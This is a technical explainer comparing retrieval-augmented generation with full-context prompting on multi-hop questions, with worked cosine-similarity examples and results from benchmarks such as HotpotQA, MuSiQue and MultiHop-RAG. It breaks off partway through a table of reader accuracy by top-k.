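# Retrieval-augmented generation versus full-context prompting: how each fails on questions that need several linked facts

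## The two ways of giving a model documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and full-context prompting are two methods for getting a large language model to answer questions from a body of text, such as a company's contracts or a few thousand encyclopedia articles. In full-context prompting, the model receives all of the text in its prompt, along with the question. In RAG, a search program picks out the pieces of text that look most relevant, and the model receives only those pieces with the question. Both methods tend to do well when a single sentence contains the answer. They do worse when the answer depends on several facts in different places, and they fail for different reasons.

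### Why documents go through the prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It usually has to hold the model's answer as well as the prompt, which leaves less room for documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The remaining 128,000 tokens are the most the model can write in reply.

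Apart from any documents it is given, a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Training stops at some date (April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra) and mostly does not include private files. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' difficulty with fast-changing or specialist information to their fixed training text.

One could keep training the model on the new documents, but that is expensive. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluations in which RAG consistently beat further training on raw text, both for facts already in the model's training data and for entirely new ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) catalogues less common methods that blend retrieved information into a model's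 output probabilities, internal representations or weights. Most of these need access to the model's internals, and customers who use a commercial model over the internet have little or none.

Supplying information through the prompt requires no such access. Language models can learn from information that appears only in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Wang and colleagues credit it for most of RAG's success. Google's *Long context* guide describes a test in which a Gemini model received a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. From that prompt alone, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

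### The two procedures

Full-context prompting takes three steps:

1. Concatenate all the documents into one long text.
2. Add the question. With long inputs Google recommends putting it at the end.
3. Send the whole prompt to the model, which writes an answer.

Full-context prompting has no step that selects text beforehand, so the model has to find the relevant parts while it works out the answer. The documents also have to fit in the context window, and a collection of 5 million tokens won't fit in a window of 1 million.

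RAG in its plainest form, which Gao and colleagues call "Naive RAG", has more parts:

1. Cut every document into segments (many papers say "chunks" or "passages").
2. Run each segment through an embedding model and store the resulting vector.
3. Run the question through the same embedding model.
4. Score every segment by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's vector.
5. Keep the *k* segments with the highest scores, the top-*k*.
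6. Concatenate those segments with the question and send them to a language model, which writes an answer.

The first two steps happen once, before any questions are asked, and the other four repeat for each question. The process uses an embedding model, which only turns text into vectors, and a language model at the end, which the research literature often calls the reader. The only segments the reader receives are those selected at step 5, so it can make up for a bad selection only with what it learned in training.

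An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand of them, that a trained neural network produces for a piece of text. Training pushes the network to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. For a question with the vector **q** and a segment with the vector **c**, each of *d* numbers, the formula is

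$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the segment is closer to the question. For example, suppose vectors had only two numbers and the question's vector were (3, 4). A segment at (8, 6) would score 48/50, or 0.96. One at (0, 5) would score 20/25, or 0.8, and one at (4, −3) would score 0. With *k* = 2, the reader would receive the first two segments but not the third.

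If *C* is the set of all segments, top-*k* selection picks the subset

$$Z_q = \underset{Z \subseteq C,\; |Z| = k}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{\mathbf{c} \in Z} \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})$$

Each term in that sum involves the question and only one segment, so no term compares one segment with another.

Wu and colleagues say there is no fixed rule for segment length, but they suggest that 128 tokens are enough for question answering, while summarization may need 512. Many embedding models also limit segment length. Those built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, accept at most 512 tokens. Shorter segments take less computation to embed, and each is more likely to contain one main idea, but a very short one can be ambiguous. Wu and colleagues give the example of the word "apple", which might mean a fruit or a company. Segments of either length make the prompt much shorter than the full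 collection. A collection of a million tokens makes about 7,800 segments of 128 tokens. If *k* is 5, the reader gets 640 tokens, fewer than one in 1,500.

Real systems vary these steps. Some score segments by the words they share with the question instead of by embeddings, most often with BM25, a formula that gives more weight to rare words. Others use BM25 to pick a hundred or more candidates, then narrow them down with embeddings. Large vector databases tend to use approximate search, which is faster than comparing the question with every segment but can miss a few of the true top-*k*. More elaborate systems rewrite the question, reorder the results or search more than once. Unless otherwise noted, "RAG" here means the six steps above, with one search that uses the question as the user asked it.

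### Questions that need several facts

The question "What is the birthplace of the director of Pulp Fiction?" needs two facts. One passage in an encyclopedia names Quentin Tarantino as the film's director, and another, probably in a different article, gives his birthplace as Knoxville, Tennessee. A question whose answer needs two or more facts from different places is a multi-hop question, and the full set of facts it needs is its evidence chain. Tarantino is the bridge entity here, meaning the person, place or thing that links one fact to the next and that the question doesn't name.

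Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. "Which came out first, Pulp Fiction or Fargo?" also needs two facts, but the question names both films, so a search can match each one. Much of RAG's trouble with multi-hop questions involves those that do have a bridge entity.

In this example, if the top-*k* segments include the passage about the film but not the one about Tarantino's birth, the reader can't answer the question from the retrieved text. Researchers therefore need two measures of a search. Any-evidence coverage is the share of questions for which the top-*k* segments contain at least one needed fact, and all-evidence coverage is the share for which they contain every needed fact. The gap between the two can be wide, since a single search often misses some of the facts.

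A modern language model very likely knows where a director as famous as Tarantino was born, and could answer correctly without any documents. Gao and colleagues point out that a RAG system may let the model use such knowledge or restrict it to the documents, depending on the task. A correct answer on a test built from Wikipedia therefore doesn't prove that the search worked. Wang and colleagues complain that most work on RAG reports improvements without checking what the model already knew.

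Five test sets come up again and again in this research:

- HotpotQA (2018) has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. In one version each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two hold the evidence and eight are distractors, meaning text that the answer doesn't need.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) has questions that its makers generated from templates, using Wikipedia articles and Wikidata, a database of structured facts.
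- MuSiQue (2022) joins two to four single-fact questions into one longer question. Its makers filtered out the ones that a model could answer by a shortcut, without following every link.
- MultiHop-RAG (2024) has 2,556 questions about news articles, most of them with evidence spread over two to four articles, and its purpose is to test RAG systems in particular.
- NoLiMa (2025) hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden.

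Unlike the others, NoLiMa requires the model to supply the second fact (that the opera house is in Dresden) from its own knowledge rather than from the text. It belongs here because it tests whether a model can link facts without relying on matching words.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Both halves of the RAG procedure took their modern form in 2020, when Karpukhin and colleagues published DPR, a system that learned to place a question's vector near the vectors of passages that answer it. The same year, Lewis and colleagues joined a retriever of this type to a text generator and called the method retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-3, which OpenAI also released in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, so a whole collection could not fit in the prompt. RAG spread widely after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Google's guide attributes its rapid adoption to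 small windows. The guide traces the growth of those windows from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, 128,000 and, with Gemini, 1 million, or about eight English novels of average length.

The strongest models now have windows of about that size. Besides GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists 1 million, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*, a catalogue entry, gives the same number for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by the input, reasoning and output, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese technology news story. An older version of Google's *Long context* guide listed a larger window, 2 million tokens, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Companies seem to have stopped competing mainly on window size, at least for now.

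If the documents fit in the prompt, searching them first may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues think the case for traditional RAG has weakened as models have improved, and they prefer full-context prompting for tasks such as reasoning over a whole book. They also note that full-context prompting costs more to run and that a longer prompt brings in more irrelevant text, and long inputs do lower accuracy. Collections too big for any context window still require some kind of selection.

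When a collection fits in the model's context window, experiments have to determine which approach works better, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, if one system searches all of Wikipedia while the other receives the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with each question, the second has a large advantage because its prompt is guaranteed to contain the evidence. A pool-matched comparison removes that advantage by starting both approaches from the same set of documents.

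## Why similarity to the question misses later facts

RAG ranks segments by how closely they match the question, but a segment can match poorly and still be essential to the answer. This mostly happens in questions with a bridge entity. In the Pulp Fiction question, which Dury (2026) also uses in *Association ≠ Similarity*, the passage about the film ranks high because the question also mentions the film, while the passage about Tarantino's birth has much less in common with the question.

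Qi, Lin and colleagues described this problem in 2019, before RAG had its name, in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*. One of their examples asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg would adapt. The author is Ernest Cline, but the question doesn't name him. They argued that similarity to the question can't be enough in such cases, because a system has to read the first search results to know what to look for next.

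### A toy example

This example uses made-up numbers. Real embeddings are much longer, and their numbers have no neat labels. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which measured how much a text is about films, birthplaces and Quentin Tarantino. "What is the birthplace of the director of Pulp Fiction?" is about films and birthplaces but doesn't mention Tarantino, so its vector might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). The collection has four segments:

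| Segment | Vector | Cosine with the question | Cosine with "Where was Quentin Tarantino born?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact: Tarantino directed Pulp Fiction | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Second fact: Tarantino was born in Knoxville | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Another director's birthplace | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Where the film was shot | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |

All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching components. Between the question and the second fact, the cosine is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36.

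If *k* is 3, the reader receives the first fact and two passages it can't use, but not the second fact, which has the lowest score of the four. Most of the second fact's vector lies along the Tarantino axis, where the question's value is zero, so that part adds nothing to the score. The passage about another director's birthplace has the highest score, 0.96, because it is almost exactly what the question describes, and being about the wrong director doesn't lower its score.

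The last column shows a different search. "Where was Quentin Tarantino born?" might have the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). With that query the second fact scores 1.00 and nothing else scores above 0.48. The segments are the same as before, but the query now contains a name that comes from the first fact. Plain RAG never runs that search, because it has only the original question to work with. (A later section covers systems that search in several steps.)

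Raising *k* to 4 would give the reader everything, but only because this collection has four segments. A real collection might have hundreds of passages about where directors were born, and any of them could score above the one needed to answer the question.

The zero is a simplification, because a real embedding model may have learned from its training text who directed a film as famous as Pulp Fiction, which would move the question's vector slightly towards Tarantino. But the model can't have learned who manages a project that appears only in a company's private files.

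### How large the gap is

*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this failure. The question asks for the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont, so the search had to find her father, George II, Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont. Instead it kept returning passages about King George II of Great Britain and a Princess Amelia, who have similar names and titles but belong to a different family.

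How often this happens depends on the type of question. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built 2WikiMultiHopQA from four types:

- Comparison questions compare things that the question names, as in "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?"
- Compositional questions chain two relations. One asks who founded the company that distributed La La Land.
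- Inference questions also chain two relations, but a single phrase covers both. Lincoln's maternal grandfather, for example, is his mother's father.
- Bridge-comparison questions compare things that the question doesn't name, such as the birth dates of the directors of La La Land and Tenet.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, scored the ten paragraphs that come with each question in 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA by their similarity to the question. Kumar then measured how well the scores separated the needed paragraphs from the distractors, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen needed paragraph scores above a randomly chosen distractor. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. Kumar reported AUC separately for needed paragraphs that contain the answer and those that don't. In a question with a bridge entity, the paragraph with the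 answer usually holds the second fact.

| Question type | Questions | AUC, needed paragraph without the answer | AUC, needed paragraph with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, compositional | 189 | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, inference | 54 | 0.972 | 0.683 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 138 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| HotpotQA, with a bridge entity | 543 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 157 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

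On compositional questions, an AUC of 0.708 means that a distractor outscores the answer paragraph about 29% of the time. With eight distractors per question, two or three of them would rank above it on average. A top-5 would often still include it, since there are only ten paragraphs to choose from. Real collections have thousands or millions of segments, and even a much lower rate of wrong orderings would put a lot of them ahead of the answer. (The rate probably would be lower, because the makers of these test sets chose distractors that resemble the question.)

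Kumar says the embedding result is close to a restatement of what similarity measures. That's fair, but the comparison rows are still informative, because every row uses the same embedding model and scoring, and the gap disappears when the question names both entities.

A better embedding model doesn't seem to close the gap. Kumar tried three models on 200 HotpotQA questions, and all three scored the paragraph without the answer higher, by 0.107 to 0.150. Song and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of a recent embedding model. The larger version found only 1.6 points more of the needed passages on MuSiQue and 1.2 points more on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

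Keyword search has the same weakness. Qi and colleagues searched 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions for the two paragraphs that each HotpotQA question needs. They compared searching with the original question to searching with two ideal queries, which they wrote with knowledge of the target paragraphs. The ideal queries improved recall by 6.68% for the first paragraph and by 49.09% for the second. No real system could write queries that good, but the difference shows that the second paragraph is the one the question itself fails to reach.

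Retrieval does worse on longer chains of facts. On MuSiQue, Kumar's AUC for all needed paragraphs fell from 0.819 on two-fact questions to 0.677 on four-fact questions. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) found a similar decline even in a system that writes a new search for every step. The system had the fact it needed at 68.5% of first steps but only 18.5% of fourth steps.

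### Whether the question names the second entity

Bacellar (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, turns the difference between question types into a rule. It applies to questions that need two passages, and it rests on two yes-or-no conditions, which Bacellar calls predicates:

- P1: the question names the second entity, meaning the subject of the second passage.
- P2: the first passage names the second entity, in a sentence that states the connection.

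If the question names the subject of the second passage, the question is the best query for finding that passage. If only the first passage names the subject, the search needs the name from there. If neither does, neither text helps much, and the method falls back on the question. The Pulp Fiction question doesn't mention Tarantino, but the passage about the film names him as the director, so the search needs that passage.

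Bacellar tested the rule on questions for which a search had already put the first passage in the top five. Either the question's vector or the first passage's vector can then serve as the query for the second passage. Bacellar measured the AUC of each and subtracted the first passage's AUC from the question's, so a positive gap means that the question worked better. The results on 2WikiMultiHopQA were:

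| Question type | Share of questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 48% | +0.650 |
| Bridge-comparison | 18% | 0.000 |
| Compositional | 22% | −0.108 |
| Inference | 12% | −0.118 |

On comparison questions, the question was a much better query than the first passage. AUC can't exceed 1, so the size of the gap means the first passage's vector had an AUC of at most 0.35, which is worse than random order. For example, a passage about Einstein is a poor query for finding a passage about Lincoln. On compositional and inference questions, the first passage was the better query, but by a much smaller margin.

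Bridge-comparison questions don't fit the rule neatly. They name two films but neither director, so P1 is false and the first passage should help. However, the gap was zero, possibly because a passage about one film names only one of the two directors.

Bacellar also relates AUC to the scores themselves:

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *S* is the second passage's similarity score minus the candidates' average score, σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and it fit the data well in six of eight combinations of question type and embedding model. A passage that scores one standard deviation above the average has an AUC of about 0.84, so it outranks about 84% of the candidates. In a collection of 10,000 segments, about 1,600 would still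 rank ahead of it. Because *S* depends on the average, a similarity score means little by itself. The second fact's 0.36 in the toy example would have ranked first if the other segments had scored 0.1.

Bacellar then tested which part of the first passage improves retrieval. In a test with 300 questions, deleting the sentence that states the link (such as "Film X was directed by Person Y") lowered retrieval performance by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points. Using only that sentence worked about as well as using the whole passage. The query therefore needs the sentence that ties the new name to the question, not just text on the right topic.

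**Why averages hide the split.** Over all the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the gap was +0.314. Comparison questions are nearly half of the sample, and their gap is six times as large as the compositional one, in the opposite direction. Weighting the four gaps by their shares gives about +0.27, close to the overall figure, and the comparison questions account for all of it. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would miss this and conclude that the first passage is useless as a query.

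Kumar's overall results for 2WikiMultiHopQA also make second facts look easier to find than they are. Similarity did slightly better on paragraphs with the answer (0.840) than on needed paragraphs without it (0.788). Kumar attributes this to the comparison questions, but those show almost no gap in either direction. The likelier cause is the 119 bridge-comparison questions, which Kumar's breakdown by type leaves out. The answer to many of those is a film title, which appears in a paragraph about a film that the question names. The paragraphs about the directors, whom the question doesn't name, don't contain the answer. Sorting paragraphs by whether they contain the answer therefore puts the second facts for these questions in the wrong group.

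The mixture of question types doesn't explain everything, though. Bacellar classes all the MuSiQue questions in a later test as ones where the first passage names the second entity and the question doesn't. Yet the question's vector beat the first passage's vector on MuSiQue too, by 0.142. A likely reason is that a good query needs both the name and the relation, and a passage about a film has the director's name but not the request for a birthplace. In the toy example, using the first fact as the query raises the second fact's score from 0.36 to 0.48, but the passage about where the film was shot still scores 0.80.

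### Adding the linking sentence to the search

Bacellar's practical proposal is a small classifier, or router, that decides for each question whether to add the linking sentence. It looks at five features of the text, such as whether the question contains comparison words and how many new names the linking sentence introduces. It then ranks candidates either by their similarity to the question alone or by a mixture:

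$$0.75\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c}) + 0.25\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{c})$$

where **q** is the question's vector, **b** is the linking sentence's and **c** is the candidate's.

Bacellar trained the router on 2WikiMultiHopQA and applied it unchanged to MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The share of questions with the second passage in the top five rose from 0.842 to 0.898 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.644 to 0.696 on MuSiQue, and from 0.856 to 0.867 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA increase could be chance.

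Most of the benefit came from the linking sentence, not from the routing. When the sentence had a weight of one half, adding it to every question gained 5.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and letting the router choose gained 6.6. A perfect router would have gained 11.7 points over the question alone.

These gains are moderate, and the toy example suggests why. If the first fact is used as the linking sentence, the mixture raises the second fact's score only from 0.36 to 0.39, and it still ranks last. Mixing in a little of the first passage can bring a second passage into the results if it ranks just below the cut, but not if it is far down the list. Bacellar also tested only questions whose first passage was already in the top five, and when a search misses that passage, there is no linking sentence to add.

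Bacellar (2026), in *BridgeRAG*, tried a heavier method, in which a language model scores each candidate passage given both the question and the first passage. For the question "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?", the model picks a passage about the film if it sees only the question, but one about Maria Shriver if it also sees a passage about Arnold Schwarzenegger. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, including the first passage raised the share of needed passages in the top five by 2.55 points on bridge-comparison questions and made roughly no difference on the other three types.

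That seems to conflict with the router study, where the first passage helped on compositional questions and made no difference on bridge-comparison ones. However, the two experiments started with different candidate passages. Those in *BridgeRAG* came from searches that a language model wrote after reading the first passage. On compositional questions, 97% of the needed passages were already in the top five before the scoring step used the first passage, so that step had little room to improve the results.

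### Learning which passages belong together

Dury's method departs further from similarity by training a small neural network on pairs of passages that serve as evidence for the same question, rather than improving the query. The passages about Pulp Fiction and Tarantino's birth would be one such pair. The network turns each passage's vector into a new one and is trained to give both passages in a pair similar new vectors. In each batch of 512 pairs, a passage's true partner has to score above the 511 other candidates.

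At search time, cosine similarity picks the 100 passages closest to the question. Dury then reorders them by a score that is half cosine similarity and half association, which measures how well the question matches the passage after the network transforms one of their two vectors. Nearly all of the improvement comes from transforming the passages. In a test on HotpotQA, transforming only the question's vector gave slightly worse results than plain similarity. Transforming the passages probably helps because it moves the vector of a passage about Tarantino's birth toward that of its partner, the passage about the film, which the question does resemble.

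Dury tested the method on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, searching a collection of 66,581 passages. Recall@5, the share of needed passages that appear in the top five results, rose from 0.831 to 0.916. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 2,359 questions where ordinary search had missed at least one of the two needed passages. For those questions, recall rose from 0.468 to 0.753.

Dury read through 50 of the rescued questions and found that the typical case was a second fact that ordinary search had ranked far down. These are some of the passages that moved:

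| Passage about | Rank by similarity | Rank with learned associations |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Dermer | 49 | 2 |
| Byron De La Beckwith | 58 | 5 |
| Theatre of the Absurd | 65 | 2 |
| The New York Jets' 1964 season | 90 | 4 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 answered 500 of the questions using the top five passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 23.0% to 29.4%.

Two of Dury's control experiments suggest that association and similarity are different signals. Training the same network on 50,000 pairs of merely similar passages lowered recall@5 to 0.810, below plain search's 0.831. Training it on evidence pairs with shuffled partners lowered recall@5 to 0.730. The gain seems to depend on having the right pairs.

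The method's main limitation is its dependence on evidence pairs from the questions it is tested on. The network that scored 0.916 had trained on those pairs, along with others. When Dury trained it only on pairs from HotpotQA's separate training questions, recall@5 was 0.832, about the same as ordinary search. On MuSiQue, the network gained 10.1 points when its training included the evaluation pairs and lost 7.6 points when it didn't. It learned which passages go together in one collection, not a general ability to recognize the second fact a question needs.

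A company applying the method to its own files would first need to know which of its passages belong together, so the 0.916 isn't an estimate of how well the method would work there. Dury used about 311 labeled pairs per 1,000 passages. Dury suggests getting pairs from citations, records of which documents people open together, or questions that a language model writes, but didn't test any of these. New documents would presumably need new pairs.

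Reordering also can't recover a passage that the initial search left out. Dury examined 50 questions on which both methods still failed. In about 40% of them, at least one needed passage wasn't among the 100 closest to the question. In another 30% or so, the right passage got lost among many others about the same popular person or thing.

### When one search is enough

Similarity works well when a single passage contains the whole answer, because the passage and the question are about the same thing. Kumar tested this on 300 questions from SQuAD, a set of single-fact questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had one correct paragraph and nine distractors from the same article, which made the test fairly hard, but similarity still reached an AUC of 0.933.

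Comparison questions that name both entities are the other easy case, with AUCs of about 0.97 throughout Kumar's results. Questions like the one about the directors of La La Land and Tenet also read like comparisons, but they aren't easy in the same way because they leave out the names that a search would need.

Some test sets contain fewer hard cases than their labels suggest. Song and colleagues built a retriever that follows clues from one passage to the next. At its smallest search setting, it found a larger share of the needed passages than plain search did, by 12.7 points on MuSiQue and 16.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by only 0.25 points on HotpotQA. They cite earlier research showing that people can answer many HotpotQA questions from a single document.

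Questions about long conversations may be easier still. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of memory systems for chatbots, two annotators checked 50 multi-hop questions from LoCoMo, a test set about long chat histories. They found that in 36 of them, every piece of evidence shared a name or a topic word with the question, and only 3 needed a bridge entity that the question left out. Consistent with this, removing the part of the system that follows links between events made no net difference to its accuracy on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. A similarity search could still fail on some of the 36, because hundreds of messages in a long chat between two friends may mention the same name, and only a few can be in the top *k*.

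## Finding some of the evidence versus finding all of it

When a search ranks later facts low, it often returns part of an evidence chain. Any-evidence coverage counts that as a success and all-evidence coverage counts it as a failure. If $E_q$ is the set of facts that question $q$ needs and $Z_q$ is the set of facts that appear somewhere in its top-*k* segments, then over a set of questions $Q$

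$$\text{any@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}[E_q\cap Z_q\neq\varnothing],\qquad \text{all@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}[E_q\subseteq Z_q]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Many papers report only recall, the average share of needed facts that the search finds. Two searches can have the same recall even if only one of them ever finds all the facts for a question. Suppose every question needs two facts. A search that always finds exactly one of them has 50% recall, 100% any-evidence coverage and 0% all-evidence coverage, so it never gives the reader a complete chain. A search that finds both facts for half the questions and nothing for the other half scores 50% on all three measures.

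A retrieval system can have higher recall than another and still find all the needed documents for fewer questions. In *QueryFlow*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2026) compared ten retrieval systems on four multi-hop test sets. On MuSiQue, HippoRAG 2 had 64.4% of the needed documents in its top ten, and their own system, QueryFlow, had 61.6%. But QueryFlow found the complete set for 37.8% of questions, and HippoRAG 2 for only 31.1%.

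### A model with independent facts

The simplest model of coverage assumes that each of the *n* facts a question needs lands in the top-*k* with the same probability *p*, and that finding one fact has no effect on finding another. Then

$$P(\text{all}) = p^n,\qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.5, the two probabilities move apart quickly as questions need more facts:

| Facts needed | At least one found | All found |
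|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25% |

If a search finds each fact independently and with the same probability, a longer chain makes it more likely to find at least one fact but less likely to find all of them. To find all the facts in a four-fact chain 90% of the time, the search would have to find each one 97.4% of the time.

Unlike in the model, the facts for a real question usually aren't equally easy to find. If a search finds the first fact 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the average is still 0.5, but it finds both only 9% of the time instead of 25%. Questions with a bridge entity tend to have this kind of imbalance. In *StratRAG* (2026), a test set for multi-hop retrieval, they made up 171 of the 200 questions used to test a search that combined keywords and embeddings. At least one needed document almost always ranked at or near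 the top, but the top two results contained only 67% of the needed documents. Since each question needs two documents, this implies that both were in the top two for between 34% and 45% of the questions.

Some questions are also easier than others, which has the opposite effect. If half the questions had *p* = 0.9 for each of two facts and the other half had *p* = 0.1, all-evidence coverage would be 41% instead of the model's 25%, and any-evidence coverage would be 59% instead of 75%. Finally, each retrieved segment leaves one fewer place for the others. With *k* = 5, retrieving all four segments that a question needs leaves room for only one distractor.

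The model's predictions can be far off on MuSiQue. In *DeFT-RAG*, Kang and Li (2026) ran 1,000 MuSiQue questions against a collection of 11,656 passages, searching once per question and giving the reader the top five passages. The last column of the table below applies the *p* that fits the two-fact questions, 0.68, to the longer ones.

| Facts needed | Full chain retrieved | Independent facts, *p* = 0.68 |
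|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 7% | 31% |
| 4 | 1% | 21% |

A single search returned all the needed facts for only 7% of three-fact questions, less than a quarter of the rate the model predicts. One of these questions asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. The performer is Kevin Drew and the city is Toronto, but the question mentions neither. The search returned passages about greyhound dogs, a model of Greyhound coach and a person named Darling.

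### Coverage on news articles

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of the gap between finding some of the evidence and finding all of it. It uses the MultiHop-RAG test set, which Tang and Yang built in *MultiHop-RAG* (2024) from 609 English-language news articles from late 2023. They extracted factual sentences and had GPT-4 restate each one as a claim. They then grouped two to four claims that shared an entity or a topic and had GPT-4 write a question that drew on all of them.

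Three types of question can be answered from the articles. Comparison questions ask whether articles agree or differ, and the answer is usually yes or no. Temporal questions ask about the order or consistency of events, and the answer is usually yes, no, "before" or "after". Inference questions describe an entity through several articles and ask for its name. (2WikiMultiHopQA uses "inference" for a different type.) Banerjee and colleagues dropped the 301 questions of a fourth type, which the articles don't answer. Of the remaining 2,255 questions, 1,078 need two facts, 779 need three and 398 need four.

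Banerjee and colleagues cut the articles into 6,296 overlapping segments of 256 tokens and ran plain RAG's similarity search for each question. They also tried single sentences as segments, and tested both versions with a small and a large OpenAI embedding model. They counted a fact as found only if the top-*k* results included the passage that Tang and Yang had marked as evidence.

| Embedding model and segments | Any evidence, *k* = 10 | All evidence, *k* = 10 | All evidence, *k* = 50 | All evidence, *k* = 100 |
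|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, sentences | 67% | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| Small, 256 tokens | 80% | 18% | 57% | 79% |
| Large, sentences | 71% | 16% | 38% | 51% |
| Large, 256 tokens | 82% | 19% | 57% | 71% |

With the large model and 256-token segments, ten segments included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%. For inference questions, they included every needed fact 8% of the time.

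The choice of embedding model made little difference at *k* = 10. Segment length mattered more, but ten sentences contain much less text than ten 256-token segments, so comparing them at the same *k* favors the longer segments. Banerjee and colleagues used the large model with 256-token segments for the rest of their MultiHop-RAG experiments, though the small model had better all-evidence coverage at *k* = 100.

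These results fit the independence model surprisingly well. Given the mix of two-, three- and four-fact questions, a *p* of 0.49 reproduces the 82% any-evidence coverage at *k* = 10. The same *p* predicts all-evidence coverage of

$$0.478\,p^2+0.345\,p^3+0.177\,p^4 \approx 0.17$$

compared with the measured 19%. The same calculation gives 7% at *k* = 4, where the measured figure was 8%, and about 57% at *k* = 50, which matches the measurement.

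MuSiQue and MultiHop-RAG probably differ because their questions are written differently. A MuSiQue question leaves out its bridge entities, so its later facts are much harder to find than its first. MultiHop-RAG questions mostly describe each fact they need. One asks whether a *Fortune* article links the Federal Reserve's rate increases to past conditions such as booming home prices, and whether a *Sydney Morning Herald* article says future decisions will depend on incoming data. Either fact can be found without the other. The low all-evidence coverage on this test set seems to come mostly from having to find several facts at once, each with roughly even odds of being found. The fit doesn't prove that the facts are independent, since unequal facts and unequal questions could cancel out.

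Tang and Yang's best setup, which used a second model to reorder the search results, had 75% of the evidence in its top ten. Their best plain search had 67%. These figures are recall, so they don't give the share of questions with complete evidence. Their plain searches still did better than the roughly 50% recall that Banerjee and colleagues' results imply, but the two teams may have used different rules for deciding whether a segment contains a fact.

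### How accuracy changes with *k*

Banerjee and colleagues then gave the segments to three readers, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used a random sample of 50 questions (13 inference, 21 comparison and 16 temporal). For comparison, each reader also answered the same questions from a prompt containing every article with a needed fact plus 20 random distractor articles, about 58,000 tokens on average.

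| Prompt | Questions with all evidence | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| Top 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
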